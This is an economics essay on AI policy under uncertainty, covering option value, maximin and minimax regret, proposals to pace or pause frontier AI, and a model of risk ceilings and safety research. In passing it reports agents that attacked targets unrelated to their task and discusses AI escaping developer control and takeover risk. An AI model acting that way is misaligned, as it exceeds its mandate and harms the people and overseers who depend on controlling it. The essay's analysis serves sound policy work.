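In this case, learning raises the value of waiting from 60 to 80. That gain of 20 is the *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes it from the option value used in investment theory, which is the net advantage of waiting. The net advantage here is only 10, because the government gives up a decade of income from the dam. Counting what a government will learn by delaying, but not what it will lose meanwhile, overstates the benefit of waiting, just as using 20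 instead of 10 would here.

### Irreversible harm and irreversible policy

The irreversibility effect can support early regulation of AI. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), it cannot recall the copies, whereas a government that restricts publication can lift the restriction later.

Policy can be irreversible too. The OECD gives a fishing fleet as an example of an investment that is hard to convert to another use, and a company's compliance system may be similar. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) cites the economist Charles Kolstad's point that a society that buys pollution controls and then learns that the pollution was mild cannot instantly get its money back. In Kolstad's model, this kind of irreversibility makes precaution a mistake. A safety policy can also outlast its usefulness for political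 reasons, as the long life of the "temporary" research tax credit suggests.

So the effect favours whichever choice is easier to undo, and which one that is depends on the AI policy in question. In regulatory guidance in force until 2023, the US government advised agencies to consider deferring a decision when they lacked data, but warned that delay has its own costs. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, points out that agencies will rarely be able to calculate those costs, because doing so requires the same information they are waiting for. A simple model can at least show which facts matter most.

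### A two-period example

Suppose a safety policy has an equal chance of halving the harm from AI or doing nothing. Without the policy, AI causes $100 billion of harm in the first year and $300 billion in all later years together. The policy costs $30 billion in the first year and $60 billion afterwards. All these numbers are invented.

If the government acts now, it finds out by the end of the year whether the measure works. A measure that works prevents 50 of harm in the first year and 150 later, at a total cost of 90, for a net gain of 110. If the measure is useless, the government tries to repeal it, but the policy survives with probability *s* (which here has nothing to do with how often a filter works). The average loss is then 30 + 60*s*. Overall,

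value of acting = ½ × 110 − ½ × (30 + 60*s*) = 40 − 30*s*.

If the government waits, it suffers the first year's harm in full, and research tells it whether the measure works with probability *q*. When research succeeds, the government adopts a working measure, for a gain of 150 − 60 = 90, and rejects a useless one, so the average gain is 45. When research fails, the government adopts the measure anyway, because it expects to prevent 75 of harm for 60. That gives an average gain of 15. Overall,

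value of waiting = 45*q* + 15(1 − *q*) = 15 + 30*q*.

Acting is better when *q* + *s* is below 25/30, or about 0.83. If both are 0.3, acting is worth 31 and waiting is worth 24. If lobbyists can raise a useless policy's chance of survival from 0.3 to 0.7, acting is worth only 19, so the government should wait.

The first year of this policy costs 30 and prevents only 25 of harm on average, so on its own it loses 5. The government accepts that loss because it learns from the first year whether to continue. Half the time the measure is useless, and knowing this saves 60, so the knowledge is worth 30 on average to a government that can act on it. Acting now therefore makes sense only if it is a better way to get usable knowledge than research.

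The result changes if the first year is more dangerous. If first-year harm is 200, the policy prevents 50 in that year on average, which more than covers its cost, and the threshold for *q* + *s* rises to about 1.67. Even if research had a 90 per cent chance of settling the question, waiting would be better only if a useless policy had more than a 77 per cent chance of surviving. In general, the threshold is the first-year harm divided by 120, so if that harm is above 240, acting now is better whatever *q* and *s* are.

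Irreversible harm has a similar effect. If first-year harm is again 100 but a measure adopted late can prevent only half as much later harm, perhaps because copies of dangerous models are already circulating, a late measure that works prevents 75 for a cost of 60. The government therefore adopts it only if research has shown that it works. Waiting is worth at most 7.5, while acting is worth at least 10 even if nobody can repeal the policy.

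The example so far favors early action by assuming that a policy always reveals whether it works. If the policy reveals this only with probability *a*, acting is worth 10 + 30*a*(1 − *s*). With *a* at 0.5 and *s* at 0.3, that is 20.5, less than the 24 from waiting when *q* is 0.3. The tax credit has this problem, because economists would struggle to tell how much new safety research it had produced at a handful of developers. A duty to test and report the results would probably produce more evidence, as long as the developers' tests measure something useful.

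The case for waiting depends on *q* in the same way. Laboratory work alone will not raise *q* for questions that need records of real use. Because the systems change so quickly, *q* must also be the chance of learning something that is still true when the government acts on it. A proposal to wait that names no study, data source or date has a low *q*, even if the field is making progress.

### Whether the prospect of learning justifies caution

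Gollier and colleagues tested whether a society should always be more careful while it waits to learn more about an irreversible harm. They modeled a product that may turn out to be toxic and whose damage builds up with use. They compared two societies that face the same risk today, only one of which expects to learn more about it, and asked whether that society should use less of the product now than the other.

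Getting better information later has two opposing effects on how much people use now. It lets them match their later use to the true danger, which makes them better off on average, so they have less reason to limit their use today. But it also makes the future more variable, because people will use a lot after good news and little after bad, and cautious people prepare for a variable future by using less now.

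Which effect is larger depends on the function *v*, which gives the welfare people get from consumption. Risk aversion is *A* = −*v*″/*v*′, and *prudence*, the strength of the motive to save against uncertainty, is *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″. Gollier and colleagues show that better information justifies using less today only if *P* is at least 2*A*. In the most common family of functions, *A* is *γ*/*c* and *P* is (*γ* + 1)/*c*, where *c* is consumption and *γ* measures relative risk aversion. The condition then holds only if *γ* is at most 1. Published estimates of *γ* range from 0.1 to 100.

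The effect can be large. In their simulation with *γ* at 0.5, going from no information to the most informative research they considered cuts today's use from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 if people cannot reverse past use. With *γ* at 2, more information increases today's use if past use is reversible, but can raise or lower it if past use is irreversible. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2005), in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, argue that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had recognized, but they also find that it fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods.

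These results concern how the prospect of learning changes the right amount of caution, not how careful a government should be in the first place. They do show that expecting to know more soon doesn't by itself justify either a precautionary limit or a delay, though both sides often argue as if it does. Models built for AI add another unknown, the productivity of safety research.

### Three decision rules and three answers

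The two-period example compares averages, or *expected values*, which requires a probability that the measure works. It treats outcomes as equally likely just because nobody knows their chances, a practice Sunstein calls arbitrary. A partial remedy is *breakeven analysis*, which means calculating how high the probability must be for acting to be the best plan. With *q* and *s* both at 0.3, it must be above about 37 per cent. A government that could only place the probability somewhere between 40 and 80 per cent could therefore still conclude that acting was the best plan.

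Sometimes people cannot give even a range like that. Economists call it *Knightian uncertainty* when people can list the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, and they have proposed rules for such cases. The *maximin* rule is to choose the plan whose worst outcome is least bad. The *minimax regret* rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest, where a plan's regret in each possible state of the world is how far it falls short of the best plan for that state. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, notes that people sometimes confuse these two rules, although they lead to the same choice only in special cases.

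The table applies all three rules to the example, with *q* and *s* at 0.3 and gains measured against never adopting the policy.

| Plan | Gain if the measure works | Gain if it is useless | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 110 | −48 | 31 | 48 |
| Wait a year | 90 | −42 | 24 | 42 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 110 |

Expected value favours acting now, minimax regret favours waiting, and maximin favours never adopting the policy at all.

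#### Maximin

The maximin result is a problem for Tokson, who relies on maximin to reject a wait-and-see approach to AI. In the example, the worst outcome is that AI does its full 400 of harm and the policy adds a cost without preventing any of it. Maximin therefore rejects the policy, and would do so even if the harm were a million times larger. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) describes a similar case, in which maximin keeps the existing policy whatever the evidence shows.

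Tokson's conclusion does follow if the uncertainty is about how large the danger is, rather than how well the policy works. Suppose everyone knows that the policy halves harm, but the harm without it could be nothing or 400. The worst case without the policy is a loss of 400, and the worst case with it is 290 (200 of harm plus 90 in costs). Under maximin, the policy is now the better choice, however unlikely the danger is.

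Maximin can also rule out regulation if the regulation might block something that would prevent a catastrophe. Suppose AI might deliver a vaccine in time to stop a pandemic. The worst outcome of slowing AI down could then be the pandemic, and if that would kill more people than any AI disaster under consideration, maximin rules out the slowdown. Sunstein says more generally that new technologies can promise "miracles" as well as catastrophes, and that eliminating AI's worst cases would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. Tokson accepts that the lost benefits of innovation could make a regulation unjustified, but maximin gives no weight to ordinary benefits because it compares only worst outcomes.

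Defenders of maximin therefore limit it to special conditions. The philosopher John Rawls thought the rule plausible when people cannot estimate probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum it guarantees, and would find the worst outcomes of the alternatives unacceptable. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner applied these conditions to environmental policy and added that the threat must be realistic. He imagines choosing between a gamble that pays $100 or gets you shot and one that pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you don't know the probabilities, giving up a possible extra $50 to avoid being shot seems obviously right.

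Few regulations are that cheap. Sunstein's *Maximin* (2020) concludes that the maximin rule is generally a bad idea for regulation because it is likely to reduce well-being. He objects that a society following it could spend everything it has on a few hazards of unknown probability and have nothing left for very bad ones that it knows are likely. He also notes that two examples earlier writers used for the rule, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, now look badly out of date.

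Sunstein defends the maximin rule, which favors the plan with the least bad worst case, against the complaint that it assumes infinite fear of risk. That complaint assumes people know the probabilities, which they don't under Knightian uncertainty. Sunstein thinks such uncertainty is rare in regulation but may arise with AI. In his view, the rule makes most sense when one plan's worst case is much worse than the other's, neither plan offers vastly greater gains, and following the rule does not mean giving up too much. By these standards, a cheap duty to report dangerous incidents is a much better candidate than a long halt to development, provided that someone uses the reports to prevent harm.

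#### Minimax regret

Minimax regret is less extreme because it is based on what each plan gives up. In the example, never adopting the policy could mean missing a gain of 110, so the rule rules out that plan. It also accounts for the danger of waiting. If first-year harm is 200, waiting could turn out 70 worse than acting, and minimax regret switches to acting now, while maximin still favors doing nothing.

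The rule's best-known weakness, which the same table shows, is that removing a plan it had already rejected can change which plan it recommends. Suppose an official removes "never adopt" from the list because nobody intends to choose it. If the measure is useless, the best remaining plan is to wait, so acting now has a regret of only 6, while waiting still has a regret of 20 if the measure works. The rule now recommends acting. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, warn that firms can exploit this weakness when a planner chooses among their projects. An AI developer or a campaign group could do the same by getting an extra option onto a regulator's list.

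Anderson and Zachary also show that a few extreme scenarios usually determine the result under both minimax regret and the version of maximin that minimizes the largest cost. A government that uses these rules to avoid arbitrary probabilities may therefore rely on an equally arbitrary choice of scenarios. This is a serious problem for AI policy, because people disagree about which disasters are realistic enough to include.

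The value of research also depends on which of the three rules is used. Knowing from the start whether the measure works would raise the expected value from 31 to 55, a gain of 24. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) measures the value of learning by how much it reduces the smallest achievable maximum regret, which here would fall from 42 to zero. Under maximin, the knowledge has no value, because in the worst case it only confirms that the measure is useless. Maximin is therefore an odd rule for deciding whether to wait for evidence, and *Learning Against Nature* (2026) rejects it for a related reason: people who follow it and are unsure how their data arose would assume that the data were uninformative and ignore them.

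Manski also concludes from minimax regret that a planner who can treat people differently should often diversify. If the policy is worth between −48 and 110 and having no policy is worth zero, then under his formula the planner applies the policy to 110/(110 + 48), or about 70 per cent, of cases. The largest regret is then about 33, compared with 48 for applying it to every case. The exempt 30 per cent would also serve as a comparison group.

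The formula assumes that how one case is treated doesn't affect the others. That might be roughly true of audits for companies that use AI in their offices, but it is false for frontier developers, because exempting one gives it an advantage over its competitors, and any catastrophe it causes would affect everyone else.

### Preparing to restrain AI

Some people hope to avoid choosing between acting and waiting by preparing to restrain AI without doing so yet. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, calls this "building the brakes" in an essay on restraining AI development. Governments would build the ability to slow or stop dangerous projects, and use it if stronger evidence showed this was necessary for safety.

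In the two-period example, a government can start a policy as soon as it decides to. Suppose instead that an unprepared government would spend a third of the later period writing rules and hiring inspectors. Waiting would then be worth a third less, or 16 instead of 24 when *q* is 0.3. Having everything ready is therefore worth up to 8 to a government that intends to wait.

Carlsmith also gives rough figures for when a pause would be worthwhile. About 0.75 per cent of the world's population dies each year, and he estimates the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 per cent a year. Even if safe superintelligence would end both dangers, a year's pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI that escapes human control by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. He expects the first few years of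 a pause to achieve that easily. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, counting only the interests of people alive today, finds that pauses of more than a few years are rarely worthwhile. Both weigh one more year of delay against its benefits, so neither supports stopping until someone can prove that AI is safe.

Preparation could also change what rivals do. In one of Carlsmith's examples, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if a country rushes to build superintelligence, 60 per cent if its rival gets there first, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to rush has reason to rush too. But if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, so the country might prefer to hold back as well. Both holding back would be more plausible if each could see that the other had ways to slow down, although a government that doubts the danger might rush anyway.

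Still, brakes do not keep every option open, and even the option of a pause may not last long. The most practical controls target computing power, because advanced chips come from a few suppliers and large data centres are hard to hide. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half. Algorithmic progress might slow during a pause, but stopping it would require monitoring researchers as well as machines, and Carlsmith finds that surveillance frightening in itself.

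A policy that pauses AI development also needs a way to let it resume. Within one country, a developer could show a regulator confidential evidence that its next system was safe and then carry on. Between the United States and China, the same procedure could reveal the developer's most valuable secrets to a rival. If countries can agree to stop but not on how to restart, they have made a commitment, and its *s* may be close to 1.

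Carlsmith worries most that international restraint would concentrate power, either in a single joint project or in a country strong enough to enforce the rules on everyone else. He also worries that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states. He suggests spreading oversight across several bodies and adding sunset clauses, but an institution powerful enough to stop the leading AI projects might not disband on schedule.

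The claim that preparation keeps options open is therefore much stronger for domestic capacity than for an international enforcement system. As Carlsmith notes, the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft without building aircraft, and an AI regulator could likewise stop a project without controlling the technology. Trained inspectors, agreed tests and a legal procedure for pausing and resuming a project would be useful for many possible levels of danger, and a government could cut funding for them if the danger proved small.

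## Checking whether a risk limit can be kept when safety productivity is unknown

A government that can slow AI development still has to decide how much to slow it. In the second half of 2026, people in and around the AI industry proposed *pacing*, which means slowing capability development enough for safety research to keep up. Under these proposals, a government would promise to keep the danger below some limit and to end the slowdown before a rival can take the lead. Whether it can keep both promises depends on a quantity nobody has measured, *safety productivity*, which is how much a given amount of safety research reduces the risk from later systems.

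### Proposals to pace frontier AI

The plan with the most numbers is the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which a group known for its AI forecasts published in August. It gives the US government four options:

- Companies stop improving frontier models for a time, for example by spending all their computing power on serving customers.
- Companies spend at least 70 per cent of their computing on customers and 25 per cent on safety research.
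- Companies use AI in their own research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier.
- Outside assessors estimate the danger from each company, which must stay below a set level, such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe a month.

A minimum share for safety research would normally encourage companies to relabel capability research as safety research, as a tax credit does. To counter this, the group proposes making companies publish the work. A company that relabelled its capability research would then pay for it alone and share the results with its competitors.

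The AI Futures Project calls its 1 per cent risk limit "enormously high". American regulators, by comparison, allow an aircraft a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight. But the group doubts that companies could easily achieve even 1 per cent while AI is improving itself. In its view, how long American companies can delay depends on how soon China would catch up. It puts the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models.

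Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a similar case without the numbers in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He thought "an extra year or two" of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that President Trump refused to slow down and that Beijing called the appeals "fearmongering".

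In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing in general. Amodei rejected a pause but said that the right choices could make the risks "very small". Under the speed limit, developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successors. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both delays are well short of a year or two, although the proposal would let an agency lengthen the wait.

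Lifland also doubts that a year or two would be enough. By December his group wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek a deal with China. It had also published a post arguing against pacing by risk assessment for now, so it no longer favoured its own fourth option in the short term.

### A regulator that must commit first

The economist Gan models one frontier developer whose computing power doubles every six months. Without regulation, the developer devotes 45 per cent of that power to customers, 50 per cent to capability research and 5 per cent to safety research. Development starts with AI that can fully automate programming and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the second half of the progress comes in the last three months.

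Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, that protects against the current model and all later ones:

hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−*S*).

Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard. The hazard is a monthly rate, so it can be greater than 1. A hazard that stays at 0.05 for a month gives about a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe in that month, and one that stays at 2.82 gives a 94 per cent chance.

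The regulator promises that the hazard will never exceed 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 per cent a month for each, and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed. The second promise covers every level because a rival could overtake the developer partway through.

The regulator has to choose its rule before it knows how productive safety research is. It cannot revise this rule later, although it could revise an adaptive speed limit. It can therefore promise only risk limits that would hold even at the lowest productivity it cannot rule out.

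### The minimum learning time

With no safety knowledge, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Researchers would have to halve it about 5.8 times to bring it under the ceiling.

A month of ordinary safety research reduces all later hazard by 8.3 per cent at the *fitted value*, the productivity Gan uses as a baseline. If the developer moves all its computing into safety, it has 20 times as much computing for safety but learns only 2.74 times as fast. This is because half of the ordinary learning needs no dedicated computing (researchers can study models already in use, for example), and the other half has diminishing returns. At that top speed, halving the hazard once takes 2.9 months, and all the halvings together take 17.2 months, calculated from unrounded figures.

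Development at full speed takes 18 months and the permitted delay is 12 months, so the regulator has 30 months. If *a* is the true productivity as a fraction of the fitted value, the minimum learning time is 17.2/*a* months. At half the fitted value, this is more than 34 months, which is longer than the regulator has. The regulator cannot keep both promises if *a* is below 17.2/30, or about 0.57.

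Changing the schedule can't avoid this limit, because the knowledge has to exist by the time the final model does, and dividing the computing differently doesn't produce it faster. The regulator would have to weaken one of its promises. By the same formula, doubling the ceiling removes one halving and lowers the threshold to about 0.48. Allowing a second year of delay lowers it to 0.41.

### Learning first, then replaying development

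A productivity above 0.57 doesn't guarantee success, because the calculation assumes that all computing goes to safety for 30 months, which leaves none for building anything. Gan therefore looks for a policy that would work in practice.

For the first 12 months, the developer does only safety research. It then repeats the original 18 months of development step for step, reaching each level of capability exactly a year later than in the original schedule. Because its computing quadrupled during the first 12 months, this development takes an eighth of its computing instead of half, and the other seven-eighths go to safety research.

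This policy fulfills both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. The threshold is higher than 0.57 mainly because advancing to the final model is itself dangerous, which doubles the hazard and requires one more halving. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan cannot offer a policy that works or show that none exists.

| Lowest productivity the regulator cannot rule out (fitted value = 1) | Can it make both promises? | Loss of services over five years |
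|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | – |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | – |
| 0.69 | Yes, with 12 months of learning | 13% |
| 1 | Yes, with 7.5 months of learning | 4.1% |

If safety research has a productivity of 0.69, half the fitted value, the policy leaves an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe, compared with about 94 per cent at full speed. Even at the fitted value, full speed carries a 75 per cent risk.

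The 13 per cent cost looks modest because computing keeps growing, so most of the value of five years of service comes near the end. But customers get nothing for the first 30 months, and a company probably could not survive that without public money. On the other hand, the figure leaves out the chance that a catastrophe ends the services for good.

The last two rows give a rough estimate of what evidence about productivity could save. A regulator that could show that productivity was at least equal to the fitted value, rather than only 0.69 of it, could cut the cost by about two-thirds. But at the fitted value, the cheaper policy leaves an 8 per cent risk, compared with 2 per cent under the more expensive one.

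### Inputs that nobody has measured

All of these results start from judgments. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18 months, the 75 per cent risk and the year of lead, and offered the first two "for the sake of example". It also guessed that a limit on risk would reduce the 75 per cent to around 40 per cent. Gan assumed that such a limit would work like a 12-month pause at the start, and calculated how productive research must be for the pause to have that effect, which gave the fitted value of 8.3 per cent a month. That value therefore depends on one group's illustration, and nobody knows whether real safety research is half or twice as productive.

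Many people think the risk is much lower than 75 per cent. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 per cent, and surveys of AI researchers in which the median estimates were 5 to 10 per cent. He reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 per cent, and the thresholds stayed at 0.57 and 0.69.

They stayed the same because he lowered the ceiling in proportion, to 0.0037 a month in the 10 per cent case. Someone who thinks AI is fairly safe might see no reason for such a strict ceiling. Gan does not study what happens if the risk is 10 per cent and the ceiling stays at 0.0492, but his formula then gives a minimum learning time of about six months and a threshold of about 0.21. So disagreement about the size of the danger matters a great deal if the government fixes the ceiling in absolute terms.

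A monthly ceiling also permits more danger than it seems to. A developer whose monthly hazard stayed at the ceiling of 0.0492 for 30 months would run a 77 per cent risk of catastrophe, slightly more than if it developed at full speed. Gan's policy does far better because its hazard is well below the ceiling most of the time. A limit on total risk over the whole period would be a more direct guarantee.

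Gan's most questionable assumption may be that lessons from early models protect fully against later ones. If half the knowledge becomes useless as capability rises, his policy needs a productivity of 1.07, which is more than the fitted value. Amodei says that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because studying alignment on the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If today's models are as primitive compared with their successors, researchers may learn much less from a year of studying them than Gan assumes.

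The risk limit also requires someone to measure the risk. The AI Futures Project points out that METR's existing risk report contains no numerical risk estimates.

### When slowing down raises the risk

If safety research achieves nothing, a slower developer simply spends longer with dangerous models. Gan finds that minimum shares for customers and safety research then raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Making developers use older models in their research raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay comes late, when the models are most dangerous. (He sets both rules to use the full year of delay, which for the second means models 21 months old.)

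A risk ceiling can also end up increasing risk. Gan's version requires 52 months of delay instead of 12 if safety research is only a quarter as productive as the fitted estimate. If the risk at full speed is still 75 per cent, the ceiling raises it by 20 percentage points, because a small monthly danger adds up over the longer delay. Fixed shares of computing make the dates certain instead, but the risk then depends on how productive the research turns out to be.

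An early 12-month pause lowers the risk by almost five points even if researchers learn nothing from it, because computing keeps growing during the pause and the developer later passes through the dangerous levels faster. But this estimate assumes that moving twice as fast is no more than twice as dangerous per month. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Forethought warns of such a sudden advance after a long pause. The piece responds to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Forethought argues that unused computing and banned algorithms would pile up during the delay, and that a single secret project could then reach superintelligence within a week.

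### Learning about harm by waiting or by using AI

In Gan's model, research makes AI less dangerous. Other economists have studied how fast to adopt AI while society finds out how dangerous it already is. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) summarizes two models with opposite results. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that uncertainty about possible disasters shrinks over time, which is a reason to adopt AI more slowly. Joshua Gans assumes that people learn about the harms by using AI, which can be a reason to adopt it faster, provided they can reverse the decision.

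An invented example shows how much depends on these assumptions. An AI system is equally likely to be safe or harmful. In its first year, it brings a gain of 5 if safe and a loss of 15 if harmful. In all later years together, it brings a gain of 40 if safe and a loss of 120 if harmful. Without more information, nobody should release it, because the expected loss is larger than the expected gain.

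| Plan | If time alone reveals the truth | If only use reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Wait a year, then decide | 20 | 0 |
| Release now, withdraw if harmful | 15 | 15 |
| Release now, with no way to withdraw | −45 | −45 |

Waiting is best under Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption about learning, while releasing the system is best under Gans's. If nobody can withdraw the system once it is released, releasing it is a disaster under either assumption.

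Guerreiro and colleagues add the option of a trial with some of the users. In their model, the chance that a trial reveals the harm is (*m*/*k*)^*α*, where *m* is the number of people in the trial, *k* is the number needed to guarantee an answer, and *α* determines how quickly the chance rises with *m*. Suppose a tenth of all users is enough to guarantee an answer in the example. A trial of that size loses 0.5 on average in the first year but saves the government from a bad decision later, so it is worth 19.5, almost as much as free information. If only a full release guarantees an answer, and the chance rises in proportion to the number of users, the same trial is worth 1.5. The case for trials therefore depends on whether a small group is enough to reveal the harm.

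They also explain why a tax on harm would not lead developers to run the right trials. Developers in the model are more optimistic than everyone else, and the regulator can't observe what they believe. If the harm would cost 100, and society puts its probability at 50 per cent but the developer puts it at 10 per cent, the developer treats a tax equal to the harm as an expected cost of 10 instead of 50. Taxing the expected harm in advance can correct the final decision to release, but may lead developers to experiment too much first. The best policy in the model has two stages. The regulator either approves a system or orders a trial of a given size, and after the trial it permits full release or withdraws the system.

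British financial regulators have used a similar procedure since 2015. It suits products such as a chatbot that gives bad financial advice, but is much less suited to the dangers that motivate the pacing proposals. In the model, harm grows with the number of users and stops when the regulator withdraws the system. An AI system that escapes its developer's control could do enormous harm without any users, and the regulator might be unable to withdraw it.

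### When to pause

Bostrom finds in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that long pauses are rarely worthwhile. He counts only effects on people alive today, so the harm from each year of delay is the loss of lives that safe superintelligence might have saved.

In a simplified example, 0.75 per cent of people die each year, the risk that AI kills everyone starts at 20 per cent, and each year of safety research halves that risk. The first four years of a pause lower the risk by 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 percentage points. A fifth year would lower it by about 0.6 points, which is less than the 0.75 per cent of people who would die that year, so the pause should end after four years if all lives count equally. If a year of research removed only a thirtieth of the risk, even the first year would not be worthwhile. Bostrom's conclusion depends on leaving out future generations and on how quickly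 safety research reduces the risk.

Gan uses a condition from Bostrom and an earlier writer, Damon Binder, to work out when a pause does the most good. The hazard that a month's pause saves is

*m* × *A* − *w*,

where *m* is the safety knowledge gained in that month, *A* is the total hazard still ahead, and *w* is the hazard of running the current model while waiting. At the start of Gan's scenario this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. It falls as development proceeds and becomes negative shortly before month 16, when the current model is already dangerous and little development remains to protect. On these assumptions, the best time to pause is at the beginning.

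In Bostrom's model, one reason to pause later is that safety research may become more productive once researchers can study stronger models and use their help. Gan tests this with a 12-month pause. If productivity triples during development but early knowledge keeps its full value, starting the pause immediately is still best. If half the early knowledge is also lost, the best start moves to about month 9, and the pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by 48 percentage points instead of 45.

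Waiting for that moment is harder under a ceiling, because the regulator has to act before the hazard crosses it. Under the same assumptions, this kind of pause cannot keep the hazard below a ceiling of 0.0492, no matter when the pause begins. With a ceiling three times as high, the pause works only if it begins between months 13.5 and 15.8. A government that wanted to pause late would have to recognize this window of about ten weeks when it began, using risk assessments that nobody yet knows how to make.

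## Choosing a first policy when evidence is weak

A government can require developers to report accidents before it has a risk estimate, and the reports would help it produce one. When evidence is weak, this is a good reason to choose a first policy partly for the evidence it will provide.

### Rules on what developers do and how they do it

Casper and colleagues divide AI rules into two kinds. *Substantive regulation* limits which systems developers may build or release and what they may do with them. *Process regulation* covers how developers work and what they document. For food, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues think weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

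The amount of computing power used to train a model can be a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A law that bans every model above a computing threshold may deprive people of a useful and harmless product if the threshold is badly chosen. The same mistake in a law that only requires developers to register such models makes a few companies fill in unnecessary forms.

A process rule can also make it better to delay a substantive one. In the two-period example, acting at once was worth $31 billion and waiting a year $24 billion, given a 30 per cent chance that research would show whether the measure works. If a reporting duty raised that chance to 60 per cent, waiting would be worth $33 billion. The government should then adopt the reporting duty immediately and postpone the measure, provided the duty costs less than $2 billion. People who want to delay substantive rules therefore have a strong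 reason to support process rules.

Some proposals could be either process rules or substantive rules. A duty to test is a process rule if developers only have to run the tests and report the results, but it becomes substantive if a bad result blocks a release.

### Fifteen ways to produce evidence

Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, which fall into five groups according to what a government would learn from them.

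| What the government would learn | Measures |
|---|---|
| Who is building what | Model registration; basic information about each model; records of computing use |
| How dangerous a system is | Developers' risk assessments; independent assessments; a government institute that evaluates systems |
| What developers do about the danger | Plans to reduce risk; security measures; shutdown procedures |
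| What happens in use | Monitoring reports; incident reports; labels on AI-generated content |
| Whether the documents can be trusted | Access for officials and the public; comparison with rivals' documents in court; whistleblower protection |

The largest gap is evidence from real use, which monitoring and incident reports would provide. None of the 15 measures directly shows where attackers go when a safeguard stops them, although labels might help investigators identify which model produced a fake.

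Companies may not write this information down unless the law requires it. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible defect can help the other side in a lawsuit. They argue that if every developer had to document its risks, and courts could compare the documents, developers would compete to show good practice.

Bommasani and his co-authors cover many of the same topics in their 2025 article in *Science*. They add that developers and testers should state who paid for a pre-release test, how much access the testers had and whether the testers could publish unfavourable results. They also point out that monitoring has no precise standards for what counts as an adverse event, who has to report it and to whom.

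The lists differ mainly in how much they would make mandatory. Casper and colleagues suggest requiring independent assessments, while the *Science* article recommends that governments encourage testing before release. But the article goes further in protecting researchers, who risk a ban or a lawsuit because testing a developer's safeguards often breaks its terms of service. It recommends legal protection for good-faith research, whereas Casper and colleagues would have developers document whether they offer such protection themselves.

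People with very different expectations about AI support measures of this kind. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) looks for agreement between forecasters who expect superintelligence soon and researchers who expect slower change. Their shared proposals include transparency, independent audits and government capacity to track AI development.

### What the law now requires

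In February 2025, by Casper and colleagues' count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 measures and partly adopted five. The United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI institute. The American position has since changed a great deal, mostly because of California, whose Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

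| Measure | United States, February 2025 | California, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal risk assessments | No | Large developers send the state summaries, normally every three months |
| Independent assessments | No | Standards and a registry for auditors, but no duty to use one |
| Plans to reduce risk | No | Large developers publish a plan and review it every year |
| Shutdown procedures | No | Recommended, but not yet law |
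| Whistleblower protection | No | Yes, for employees who report serious risks |
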